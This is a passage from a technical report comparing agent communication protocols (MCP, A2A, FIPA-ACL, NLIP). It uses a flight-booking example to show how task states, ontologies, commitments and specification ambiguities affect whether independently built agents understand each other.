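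A message consists of one or more parts, each containing text, a file's contents, a link to a file or structured data. The format specifies who is speaking and what kind of content each part holds, but it doesn't constrain the content itself. For example, A2A requires its own timestamps to follow one international format in universal time, but a client may still write "on 10/12" in a text part, and the travel agent may read that as 10 December or 12 October.

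The travel agent may answer a simple request with a message. For longer work it creates a task, the unit of work that both sides can then track, and gives it an ID. The client can't choose the ID itself. A task is always in one of nine states (each name begins with `TASK_STATE_` in the actual messages):

| State | What it might mean for the flight | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The travel agent has acknowledged the request | Yes |
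| WORKING | It is comparing fares | Yes |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | It needs to know which Springfield | Yes, after an answer |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | It needs permission to charge a card | Yes, after permission |
| COMPLETED | It has finished successfully | No |
| FAILED | The work ended in an error | No |
| CANCELED | The work stopped before it was finished | No |
| REJECTED | It has decided not to do the job | No |
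| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | Unclear |

With these states, agents do not have to guess whether another agent's silence means that it is still busy, has finished or has given up. The client can ask for the current state at any time. If the travel agent supports it, the client can also keep a connection open for live updates or give an address where the travel agent can send them.

Choosing among the states still takes judgement. Suppose every flight to Springfield is full. The travel agent could report FAILED, because it couldn't book a seat. It could report REJECTED, which covers cases where an agent discovers partway through a task that it can't proceed. Or it could report COMPLETED and return a note that no seats are available. A client that automatically retries failed tasks but drops rejected ones will behave differently in each case.

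The specification is also inconsistent about how long the client must wait for a first reply. It requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, but its description of the settings for that operation makes it wait, by default, until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare thinks the operation is meant to wait, and suspects that this causes many of the timeouts developers run into.

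If the travel agent notices that there are two Springfields, it can pause the task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-5",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "contextId": "ctx-5",
        "taskId": "task-81",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Springfield, Missouri, or Springfield, Illinois?" }]
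      }
    }
  }
}
```

The assistant, or the user if the assistant passes the question on, answers with a new message that carries the same task ID:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-3",
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Missouri" }]
  }
}
```

The ID matches the one-word answer to the right question even if the assistant has five bookings under way. A2A Protocol also uses a flight booking to illustrate this state. A client asks for a flight without naming any cities, the agent asks where from and where to, and the client answers San Francisco to New York. The example ends there without a date, so a real agent would have to ask a second question or pick a day.

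When the work is done, the travel agent returns its output as an artifact, which is A2A's term for a result and has the same kinds of parts as a message:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-5",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "artifactId": "art-1",
        "name": "itinerary",
        "parts": [
          {
            "data": { "airport": "SGF", "date": "2026-12-14", "status": "held" },
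            "mediaType": "application/json"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A travel agent can mark an A2A task as complete when the seat is only on hold. If its developer thinks of a booking as a reservation and the assistant's developer thinks of it as a paid ticket, both programs can follow A2A correctly and the user may still have no flight. The warning that the hold expires on Friday belongs in the task's artifact, because a client that loses its connection may miss a status message, and the specification forbids developers to rely on messages for critical information.

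"Cancel" can mislead in a similar way. A2A's cancel operation stops the agent's work on a task. Once the task is complete, the operation returns an error, and the booking stands. A2A Protocol's guide *Life of a Task* explains that a finished task can't restart, so a client that wants to change or undo something must start a new task in the same conversation. To give up the seat, the assistant has to send a new request asking the travel agent, in words, to cancel the flight.

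As with the dropped phone call at the start of this report, the connection may fail just after the assistant sends its request, leaving it without confirmation that a task exists. Resending is harmless if the travel agent detects the repeated `messageId`, but A2A permits agents to check for duplicates without requiring it. If the agent doesn't check, resending may buy two tickets. A careful client would list its recent tasks before resending, which A2A supports, but developers don't have to include this step.

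The agents could also use messages to agree on what the job includes before a task begins. *Life of a Task* describes this pattern, but the agents negotiate in whatever words they choose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that A2A lacks structured negotiation over scope, cost and liability before an agent commits to a job.

### When to ask

MCP and A2A both give agents a good way to clarify an ambiguous request, such as by asking which Springfield the user meant, but neither can make an agent notice that it should ask. *Life of a Task* leaves the decision to ask to the serving agent, as the expert in its field, and advises it to ask when it can't tell which earlier result a follow-up request refers to.

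The more a mistake would cost, the surer an agent should be before it acts without asking. Suppose the travel agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong booking costs C dollars, and a question always gets the right answer but causes delay and annoyance equivalent to losing c dollars. The agent should ask when (1 − p)C is greater than c. If a wrong ticket costs $300 and c is $2, it should ask unless it is more than 99.3% sure. If it is only placing a free hold, and a mistake would waste $5 worth of time, it should go ahead once it is more than 60% sure.

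The assistant probably knows these costs better than the travel agent, since it knows whether the user is in a hurry and whether the employer is paying. But neither protocol has a standard field for them, so the travel agent has to rely on a general habit of asking often or rarely. Models seem to ask rarely, as Gemini and Gemma did in Tessera and colleagues' survival game. A state for requesting input would help such models only if it also prompted them to use it.

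### One task on both protocols

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same system twice at the University of York, once on each protocol. The system turns a description in ordinary English, such as one of a library with its books and authors, into a formal model that other software can use to generate code.

Four agents share the work. A collaboration agent runs the process and sends the description to a solution agent, which uses a language model to write the formal model. A syntactic supervisor checks the grammar with a conventional parser. A semantic supervisor then uses a language model to check whether the formal model matches the description. If either supervisor finds a fault, the collaboration agent sends the comments back to the solution agent to try again, up to a fixed limit.

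The team assessed the protocols against seven requirements, which it drew from earlier surveys and from partners in banking, aerospace and other industries:

| Requirement | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Clients can find agents and read what they do | Met | Met |
| Messages can separate text from structured data | Met | Met |
| An agent can ask for clarification and continue | Not met | Met |
| Clients can poll for progress or receive live updates | Met | Met |
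| Developers can trace a whole collaboration | Partly met | Partly met |
| Agents can use different languages and frameworks | Met | Met |
| Servers can control access | Met | Met |

In the MCP version, each agent was a server with a single tool, and the developers had to write their own code to manage conversation state and task life cycles. A2A had built-in support for both. Neither protocol could link the records of all the agents' work on one job, so both versions used a separate monitoring product to do this.

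A2A's extra features made its version of the program longer, at 1,898 lines of code compared with 1,255 for MCP. Delegating from one agent to another took six steps in A2A, from finding the other agent to handling completion, and two in MCP.

Predoaia and colleagues found that MCP failed only one requirement, support for clarification. They judged this from the specifications, since none of their agents asked for clarification, and they finished before MCP's July version came out. Under that version, the solution agent could return an `input_required` result and continue once it had an answer, which would meet most of the requirement. Developers would still have to keep track of anything that lasts beyond a single call.

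The study provides good evidence that either protocol can connect programs written in different languages. The grammar checker, written in Java because its parser was, worked with agents written in Python. The study is much weaker evidence on whether a protocol can replace shared implicit conventions, because one team wrote all four agents and fixed the workflow in advance, and the two agents that used a language model both used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

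Even in this controlled setting, the developers needed an agent just to check meaning. This semantic supervisor was application code in both versions, and each protocol only carried its result.

### What the benchmarks measure

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares A2A with three other agent communication protocols, ACP, ANP and Agora. It leaves out MCP because MCP deals with tools. Each test keeps the workflow, language model, prompts and hardware the same and changes only the protocol. The benchmark measures task success, response time, message volume, and robustness when agents fail.

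The largest difference in speed came from a test in which one coordinator divided 1,000 queries among four workers. The fastest protocol finished in 40.28 minutes and the slowest in 54.97, which is 36.5% longer. ACP had the shortest average response time, at 9.66 seconds, and Agora averaged 13.14.

In another test, Du and colleagues shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin later. They compared how many answers the agents found just before a failure and just after recovery. Agents using A2A kept 98.85% of their earlier rate, compared with 92.41% for ACP, 86.96% for ANP and 81.29% for Agora.

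These results are useful for choosing a protocol, but speed, overhead and fault recovery don't measure whether agents understand each other. A team of agents could do well on all three while sending the wrong airport code.

When agents answered questions about documents together, teams using A2A averaged 9.29 successful tasks and teams using the next-best protocol averaged 7.28. Since the prompts and the flow of messages were the same, the gap probably reflects how each protocol's software handles connections and retries, although the scores alone can't confirm that. All the teams also used the same language model, so its habits could have filled gaps in meaning under any of the protocols.

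The same project built a router that chooses a protocol for each part of a system and translates messages between parts that use different ones. The translation moves content from one protocol's fields to another's without changing it, so "Book a flight to Springfield" would remain just as ambiguous after passing from A2A to ACP. A simple program can do this without any information about flights, which suggests that switching between these protocols does little to settle what a request means. Yuan and colleagues' survey of 18 protocols reached a similar view from the specifications.

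*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) compares the efficiency of MCP, A2A and a mixture of the two, measured by cost and the amount of text the models process. MCP did better on simple lookups because it doesn't require finding an agent and delegating to it. A2A did better on complex queries because each specialist agent keeps only its own part of the work in its context, while a single MCP client accumulates everything.

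None of these three studies compares coordination with and without a standard protocol while holding the models fixed. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same incomplete bookings to pairs of copies of the same model and to pairs of different models. Half of the pairs would communicate in free text and half through A2A. Researchers would then measure how often both agents had the same airport, the same date, the same view of whether the job was finished and the same understanding of "booked", scoring each one separately.

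If A2A can replace shared habits, it should help the mixed pairs catch up with the copies. Judging by what the specification fixes, they would probably catch up on whether the job was finished. They would probably improve much less on the airport and the meaning of "booked", unless having a state for asking questions led the models to ask more questions.

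## Attempts to standardise what messages mean

Neither MCP nor A2A specifies whether a "held" seat counts as booked. In the 1990s, researchers tried to settle such questions with standards that defined a message's meaning as well as its format.

### Performatives, content languages and ontologies

These standards drew on speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer referee, whose call of "foul" makes it a foul, while the same word from a player has no effect on the game.

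The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came first. Each message starts with a performative, a word for the act the sender is performing, such as telling or asking. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, then developed a successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). Its library of message types, FIPA (2002), defines 22 performatives, including inform, request, propose and refuse.

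In this format, the travel agent from the flight example could report the held seat like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name travel-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name assistant))
  :content "((status booking81 held))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology air-travel)
```

The performative is `inform`. The `language` field names the content language, the formal notation in which the sender writes the content. The `ontology` field names a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as `status` and `held`. An air-travel ontology might define `held` as "reserved without payment until a stated time" and include a rule that no booking can be both held and ticketed.

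According to *CBCL* (2026), the computer scientist Tom Gruber worked out that agents using an ontology must commit to its published definitions, but each can store and process its own knowledge in any way. Gruber left open how people would agree on the definitions.

FIPA's performatives are more exact than A2A's task states. An agent that receives `failure` is entitled to believe that the action was feasible when the sender attempted it, so a booking agent would be wrong to send it if every flight was already full. `cancel` means only that the sender no longer intends the receiver to do something. A sender that wants the receiver to stop has to make a new request, which the receiver may ignore. But in a footnote, FIPA recommends `cancel` for ending subscriptions while admitting that the formal definition may not cover this use, so developers still had to know a practice that the definitions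 left out.

### The definition of "inform"

Let i be the travel agent, j the assistant, and φ the proposition that the seat is held. FIPA gives `inform` this precondition and intended effect:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that the travel agent believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the assistant believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uifⱼφ means that the assistant leans one way without being sure. The travel agent may therefore send the message only if it believes the seat is held and doesn't believe the assistant already has a view on this. It must also intend the effect, which is that the assistant comes to believe the seat is held. The assistant is entitled to conclude from the message that the travel agent believes φ and wants the assistant to believe it too. Whether the assistant does believe it depends on how much it trusts the travel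 agent.

This style of definition comes from research on automated planning. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) trace it to 1979 work by Cohen and Perrault, who described speech acts the way planning programs describe physical actions, by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. Just as a robot can plan to turn a handle to open a door, an agent can plan to inform another agent so that the other agent knows something.

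The travel agent should send `confirm` instead of `inform` if it knows that the assistant is unsure whether the seat is held, and `disconfirm` if it thinks the assistant believes the opposite of what it wants to convey. The precondition for `inform` also rules out a closing recap such as "So the seat is held until Friday" if the travel agent knows that the assistant already believes it, although people often use recaps to catch misunderstandings.

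### The contract net

Agents also need rules for whole conversations. The contract net, which Reid Smith designed around 1980, is a protocol for giving a job to one of several bidders. FIPA's performatives include all the messages it needs:

1. A buyer sends a call for proposals to several sellers. In FIPA's example, the buyer wants 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10.
2. Each seller proposes a price or refuses.
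3. The buyer accepts one proposal, perhaps with a condition attached, and rejects the others.
4. The chosen seller does the job and informs the buyer, or reports a failure and the reason for it.

The protocol specifies which agent sends the next message and which messages it may send. A seller's proposal doesn't become a sale until the buyer accepts it.

The price in FIPA's example is a number with no currency or unit. Suppose one seller quotes 7 per box and another quotes 8 for all 50 boxes. A buyer that compares only the numbers will choose 7 and owe 350 instead of 8, although every message was valid. To prevent this, the agents must rely on the `fruit-market` ontology named in the message.

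Fleming and colleagues point out that FIPA's ontology field was only a label. If two agents didn't already share the same ontology, the standard gave them no way to reconcile their vocabularies. An agent that didn't recognise the ontology's name could reply `not-understood`, the only performative that every FIPA agent had to support. It could include a reason, but FIPA warns that the other agent might not understand the reason either. A seller with an outdated copy of the `fruit-market` ontology would recognise the name and send its quote without detecting the mismatch.

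### Singh's objection

In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that a communication standard can't rest on private beliefs and intentions, because people need to be able to tell which party broke the rules when an exchange goes wrong. Suppose the travel agent informs the assistant that a seat is held, but there is no seat. By FIPA's definition, the travel agent broke the rules if it didn't believe its message, but not if it was mistaken. An outside observer can't tell which happened, because the message and the missing seat are the same in both cases.

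Reading the travel agent's code may not show what it believes. A booking script might contain a variable called `held`, but there is no way to determine whether the script believes anything, so its developer can claim it has whatever belief would make it compliant. A language model may write out its reasoning, but the other company in a deal usually can't see it, and the written reasoning may not match what determined the model's output.

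FIPA's definitions also assume that agents are sincere, and a footnote puts insincere agents outside the standard's scope. This excludes much of commerce, where a buyer of plums, for example, may well pretend that its limit is 8 when it would pay 10.

Frank Dignum describes an advantage of fixed meanings in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, a collection of position statements by Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013). If both agents know what a request means in general, they can choose suitable messages without knowing exactly which conversation rules the other follows. But definitions that refer only to public facts would give the same benefit.

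### Messages as public commitments

Singh and others proposed defining messages by the commitments they create. As Chopra and colleagues define it, a commitment means that a debtor owes a creditor a promised result if a condition comes true. For the held seat, the debtor is the travel agent, the creditor is the user, the condition is payment of $300 by the end of Friday, and the result is a ticket within 24 hours of payment.

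| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| On Monday, the travel agent reports that it is holding the seat | Creates it |
| The user pays at noon on Thursday | Makes it unconditional, so the travel agent owes a ticket |
| The ticket arrives on Thursday evening | Discharges it |
| Alternatively, no ticket has arrived by noon on Friday | Violates it |
| Alternatively, Friday ends without a payment | Ends it, with no violation |

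An auditor can check every row from the messages, the payment record and the ticket, without knowing what either agent believed. If "held" means this commitment exists, it can't also mean that the user has a ticket. Switching to such definitions wouldn't have required a new message format, since Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a set of messages by their effects on commitments and kept the syntax compatible with FIPA-ACL.

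Even with commitments, the parties need a shared definition of "ticket", because otherwise it is unclear whether a standby ticket fulfils the commitment. They can also disagree about timing. If the user pays one minute before midnight on Friday and the payment arrives two minutes later, the user may think the travel agent owes a ticket while the travel agent thinks the offer has lapsed. Amit Chopra, who describes this general problem in the 2013 collection, had worked out rules for updating commitments that avoid such disagreements when messages cross.

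Dignum objected that nothing in the definition of a commitment makes an agent keep it, so commitments only move the problem elsewhere. Chopra replied that commitments are meant only to establish who broke a promise, leaving the penalty to some other institution. That answers Singh's original complaint, which was about detecting violations, but it is less help to an agent deciding whether to rely on a stranger's promise.

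By 2013, all nine contributors to the collection agreed that message definitions for open systems should rest on social facts and that FIPA's did not suit such systems. Several had developed commitment-based approaches themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis disagreed with the others about commitment. They thought that convention is more basic, and that an agent doesn't take on an obligation just by stating a fact.

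Singh went further and gave up on universal definitions. A price quote, for example, can be a report of the last trade on a stock exchange, a firm offer in a shop, or both in an auction. He proposed that each community of users define its own messages and publish the definitions. Singh (2018) observed in *Service-Oriented Computing* that standard meanings rarely suffice, so it was already common for developers to add layers of meaning without documenting them. Those layers are implicit conventions shared by developers rather than models.

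### Why these languages saw limited use

Semantic-web services were a related effort in the 2000s. OWL-S, one of the main languages for them, described a web service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects in terms taken from an ontology, so that programs could find and combine services by themselves. Yuan and colleagues say that KQML, FIPA-ACL and OWL-S struggled because their ontologies took a lot of work to maintain, their designs were rigid, and they fitted poorly with the simpler interfaces that companies were putting on the web. They don't test these explanations, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison, but there is historical evidence against some of them.

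Rigidity is unlikely to be the main reason these languages saw limited use. *CBCL* notes that KQML let communities add new performatives by agreement. Users did, and their dialects diverged until agents from different projects couldn't understand each other. FIPA fixed its definitions to prevent this, but its language saw limited use too.

Flawed definitions can't explain much either. JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered FIPA's message types without implementing their formal meanings, which suggests that developers could ignore the beliefs and intentions in those definitions. Commitments answered Singh's objection, but in 2013 Chopra and colleagues found that developers still had almost no tools for using them.

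Maintaining an ontology took work, but industries do such work when enough business depends on a shared vocabulary. Airlines, for example, have long maintained a common list of airport codes, so SGF and SPI are unambiguous. An ontology for agents had to cover far more terms, because programs in the 1990s had no other source of meaning, and the people writing it could expect little benefit until other companies adopted it.

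Few companies had much need for a public standard for what messages mean. Poslad (2007) reports in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* that most agent designs since the mid-1980s had led to systems of similar agents from a single developer, who can settle meanings in shared code or in conversation. But poor standards may also have discouraged developers from connecting their agents, so this pattern doesn't prove that demand was weak.

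Simpler web interfaces gave companies another way to connect their systems. A programmer reads an airline's documentation, works out what "held" means and writes a program accordingly, doing the interpreting that an ontology was supposed to make unnecessary. This helps explain why companies didn't return to agent languages later, but it doesn't explain why KQML's dialects diverged, because they had already done so by 1998, before such interfaces were common.

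Low demand was probably the main reason, and the effort ontologies required made it worse. If so, the 1990s experience is only weak evidence against shared vocabularies today, when many companies want their agents to work with other companies' agents.

### What current protocols specify about meaning

Yuan and colleagues scored the 18 protocols in their survey on nine features, three each for delivery, form and meaning. They relied mainly on official specifications and stated design goals. A protocol got full marks for a feature if it explicitly supports it, partial marks if support is indirect or depends on the implementation, and none if there is little or no explicit support.

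The table gives the scores for MCP, A2A and two less familiar protocols, Agora and PXP. Agora lets agents write and reuse their own protocols, and in PXP, agents exchange predictions and explanations.

| Feature | MCP | A2A | Agora | PXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Streaming | Full | Full | Partial | None |
| Security | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| Message schemas | Full | Full | Full | Full |
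| Task or session life cycle | Partial | Full | Partial | Full |
| Error handling | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Clarification | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Shared context | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Verification | None | Partial | Full | Full |

Verification here means checking that a plan or result fits the intended outcome, such as whether a price is in the right currency. The survey credits only a few protocols, including A2A, Agora and PXP, with fairly explicit support for meaning. Most of the others leave meaning largely to application developers, who put it into prompts, wrappers and adapters. Singh complained about much the same practice, though prompts are a new place to keep undocumented meanings.

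Yuan and colleagues call the scores an interpretive summary rather than a ranking, and their treatment of A2A shows how much the scores depend on interpretation. The table gives A2A full marks for clarification, but elsewhere the survey lists it among the protocols with no built-in way to ask which Springfield a user means. Both judgements are defensible, since A2A has a task state for requesting input but no rule about when to use it. MCP's clarification score is now out of date because its July 2026 version includes an `input_required` result. The scores also cannot show whether a feature improves understanding.

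### The Natural Language Interaction Protocol

A newer standard takes nearly the opposite approach to FIPA's. Ecma International (2025), the body that standardises JavaScript, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. It standardises an envelope and leaves most of the content to ordinary language. The travel agent could report the held seat like this:

```json
{
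  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "I'm holding a seat to Springfield on 14 December."
}
```

Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the core standard, requires these three fields. A message can also have a type and a list of further parts, each with an optional label. It can carry structured data, images, sound or a location. Every conforming agent must be able to handle English text. The receiving agent decides how to interpret a message's type, unless it is the type reserved for control messages.

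Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a set of slides, explains the reasoning using the example of a program that runs on port 8000 of the local machine. One agent stores the program's location as a host and a port, and another stores it as a single address, `localhost:8000`. Most protocols would make both agents use the same structure. With NLIP, one agent sends "I am running on port 8000 locally" and the other's language model converts the sentence into its own format. Either developer can then change their agent's format without breaking the connection.

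The slides also show a misunderstanding being corrected. An agent tells a registry that it is idempotent, meaning that repeating a request to it has no further effect, but the registry's model records the opposite. The registry then asks the agent to confirm the entry, the agent points out the error, and the registry fixes it.

This works because the registry checks, but the core standard's list of mandatory exchanges doesn't include such a read-back. A read-back can also fail to expose a difference in meaning. If the assistant replies, "So you're holding a seat for 14 December?", the travel agent will agree, even if the assistant thinks the user now has a ticket. The assistant would have to ask, "Does the user still need to pay?", and it would ask that only if it already suspected the problem.

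The standard's own wording shows how ordinary language can mislead. One clause makes "control" a possible value of the message type. A later clause tells agents how to respond when the "control field" is set to true, but the standard lists no such field. The draft in *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (Aiyagari, Babu and colleagues, 2025) did have one, so the later clause is probably left over from it. A developer who knows the draft can guess what the clause means, but a newcomer may add a field that other agents ignore.

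Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, warn that specialised meanings can drift as messages pass between systems. They don't claim that NLIP makes ontologies unnecessary, and they suggest adding references to ontologies, structured data and local checks. They also describe labels as hints that the parties can use to define their own conventions, for example to mark one location as a pick-up point and another as a drop-off.

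The performance tests so far measure speed. In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) timed the same workflow with NLIP and A2A. On one machine, a simple hand-off took 7.92 milliseconds with NLIP and 66.14 with A2A's standard software library, mostly because that library took longer to set up connections. When the workflow included work by a language model, it took 777.50 milliseconds with NLIP, 858.76 with the standard A2A library and 780.72 with another A2A library. The researchers work at IBM and Red Hat, which both helped to write NLIP. They didn't test whether the receiving agent understood the messages.

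### Whether ordinary language can replace an ontology

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) takes the optimistic view that agents with language models can negotiate meaning as they communicate, so developers no longer need to design and share ontologies. This is probably close to the truth for ordinary words. A 1990s program that didn't recognise `fruit-market` could only reply that it hadn't understood. A current model will have learned what a plum is and that a price needs a currency, and may reply with a question about whether the price is per box.

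An ontology also settles cases where ordinary usage varies. Fluent English speakers disagree about what "next Tuesday" means and whether a held seat is "booked", which is why contracts define their terms. Software can also check content directly against an ontology's rules, for instance by rejecting a booking that is both held and ticketed, whereas a model has to interpret a plain sentence before software can check it.

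As an invented example, suppose a job depends on 17 ordinary words and three trade terms. Two models interpret each ordinary word the same way with probability 0.995, and each trade term with probability 0.8. If these probabilities are independent, the models agree on all 20 terms 0.995¹⁷ × 0.8³, or 47%, of the time. Publishing definitions that raise agreement on each trade term to 0.99 raises the chance of full agreement to 89%. Perfect definitions of the ordinary words would raise it only to 51%. The example illustrates how language models may have made ontologies easier to build. Developers in the 1990s had to define every term, and now they may need to define only the few on which usage varies.

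Relying on ordinary language still means relying on implicit convention. Dictionaries and grammars describe English, but no document states all the habits speakers use to interpret each other, and models learn those habits in training. These habits are much more widely shared than those peculiar to one model, because developers train their models on much of the same human writing. NLIP's designers can therefore reasonably expect models from different companies to understand most sentences alike. This expectation is weakest where human writing supports several readings and each model has its own default, as in Hayler and colleagues' light-signal game.

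Implicit conventions can also change without notice. An ontology can have a version number, which lets two agents check that they use the same version, but an NLIP message identifies its language only as "English". If a developer updates the assistant's model and the new one treats a held seat as a booked one, nothing in the message format will alert the travel agent.

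## Whether independent builders read one specification alike

Suppose a standard for flight bookings requires airlines to hold an unpaid seat "until Friday". One programmer writes airline software that releases the seat when Friday begins. Another writes a travel agent program that pays on Friday morning. Both programs follow the rule, but the booking fails because the seat has already been released. If one person had written both programs, they would probably have used the same reading in each, and nobody would have noticed that the rule has two.

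Where a specification leaves a choice open, each builder chooses by habit, and the programs work together only if those habits match. The builders are then relying on implicit conventions again, whether they are people or language models that write code.

### Gaps and forks

*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines such underspecification by counting the next states that a specification allows for each state a program can reach and each valid message that can arrive in that state. If there is exactly one, the specification settles the case. If there are none, it has a gap, because it contains no rule for the case. If there are two or more, it has a fork, because several outcomes fit the rule, as with "until Friday".

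They looked for both in the standards for 5G mobile networks, which define message formats formally but describe in prose what equipment should do with each message. Language models searched 36 procedures from six protocols. One model proposed 197 cases, and 185 were confirmed, either by two experts who agreed that the text left the case open or by a review of two implementations' code that showed they handled it differently.

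The researchers also tested those two implementations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, which separate teams had built. They confirmed 60 divergences, and in 32 of them the programs took conflicting actions. In one case, a base station receives a command from the network to release some of a phone's data sessions, including one that is no longer active. The specification has no rule for this. OpenAirInterface skips the inactive session, releases the others and keeps the phone connected. srsRAN rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone.

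The search deliberately targeted divergences, so the 60 it found don't show how often they occur. In these cases, OpenAirInterface tends to tolerate doubtful input and continue, while srsRAN tends to check input first and reject it if it is doubtful. Each project seems to follow its own convention for doubtful input, and neither convention is in the standard.

Older standards also leave some choices to builders. Servers for the domain name system, which translates names into internet addresses, must raise a serial number whenever their data changes, but the standard doesn't specify by how much. After one update containing three changes, two server programs raised the number by one and another raised it by three.

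### Two independent implementations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's protocol standards, has a rule that helps expose such problems. A specification can become an Internet Standard, the top level, only if at least two independent implementations work together and are widely used. Independence matters because two programs from one team share the team's unwritten assumptions, much as two copies of a model share habits. A separate team's travel agent would have exposed the ambiguity in "until Friday" the first time it paid on a Friday.

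Separate teams can still think alike, however. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, recount a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, which showed that programs written independently needn't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee later explained why. Some inputs are hard for everyone. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, two programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

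E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

which exceeds the figure for independent failures, (E[θ])², by the variance in difficulty. Suppose programs fail half the time on a tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. Independent failures would coincide on 0.25% of inputs, but these coincide on 2.5%.

Separate teams can also read a specification the same way because they share an assumption. Two teams from the same country may both take "until Friday" to include Friday and pass the IETF's test, leaving the ambiguity for a third team to find. Using language models as the programmers doesn't remove the problem. Almeida and colleagues generated programs with 14 models and found that pairing different programs can improve reliability, but that correlated failures remain.

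### The robustness principle

The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol acknowledged that readers might interpret it in different ways, so it advised that programs be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This advice became known as the robustness principle.

A liberal receiver has to guess what an odd message means, and two receivers can guess differently. The standard for JSON, the format of the messages in the flight examples, recommends that field names be unique but doesn't require it. A carelessly written assistant may therefore send this:

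```json
{ "seats": 1, "seats": 2 }
```

If the travel agent keeps the first value and the airline keeps the last, the agent charges for one seat while the airline holds two. The assistant, the travel agent and the airline all comply with the standard. If either receiver rejected the message, the assistant's developer would find the mistake.

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that tolerance also causes harm that builds up over time. When receivers tolerate an error, the developer who made it has no reason to fix it. The error spreads, and newcomers then have to tolerate or even reproduce it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, allows a client to list its extensions in any order. But some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extension in the client's opening message was empty, so clients had to put a non-empty one last. This was an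 ordinary implicit convention, which each developer followed because of what other people's software did.

Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable situations. If most existing programs reject errors, a new program has to comply with the specification before anyone can use it. If most tolerate errors, a new program has to tolerate the same ones. This is also a coordination game among developers, and its outcome depends largely on the early implementations.

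Their remedy is to keep maintaining the specification. Programs should reject undefined input with a clear error message, and developers should report the case so somebody can add a rule for it. One example is BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes. Its specification required a program to reset the whole session after an invalid update, but many programs did something milder, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard wrote this practice down and gave precise rules for each kind of error.

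Strictness cuts off anyone who can't update their software, and the document had broad but not unanimous approval from the internet body that published it. Strictness may also be harder to achieve with language models, which are extremely liberal receivers. They accept almost any message and infer what the sender probably meant. Those inferences may usually be right, but when an incomplete message works, the sender doesn't learn what was missing from it.

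### Hyrum's law

Even valid messages can create unwritten conventions. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what its documentation specifies.

Suppose an airline's search tool lists flights from cheapest to most expensive, although its description doesn't specify an order. An assistant's developer notices this and has the assistant book the first flight. A second airline implements the same description but lists flights by departure time. The assistant now books the earliest flight instead of the cheapest, even though both airlines have followed the description.

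*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes a case from a computer chip factory. One software component collected measurements for its own use. When its developer changed what it collected, other teams complained because they had come to depend on the private data. Fixing bugs also caused trouble, because teams that had compensated for an error were now overcompensating.

If a specification doesn't say what order results come in, builders may rely on the order that one implementation happens to use. The specification can prevent this by promising an order. A developer who doesn't want to promise one can shuffle the results so that nobody relies on their order. The Go programming language does this when a program loops over a map, one of its basic data structures.

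### Conformance tests

Conformance tests send a program prepared messages and check its responses against the specification. They can catch mistakes that a careful reader misses, but only in the cases the test writers thought to include.

The booking tool described earlier takes a "departure date, YYYY-MM-DD". One developer uses the local date at the airport and another uses the date in universal time, and both readings follow the text. Both programs pass a test with a noon flight from Missouri, because noon there in December is 6 p.m. the same day in universal time. But an 8 p.m. flight leaves at 2 a.m. the next day in universal time, so the two programs give it different dates.

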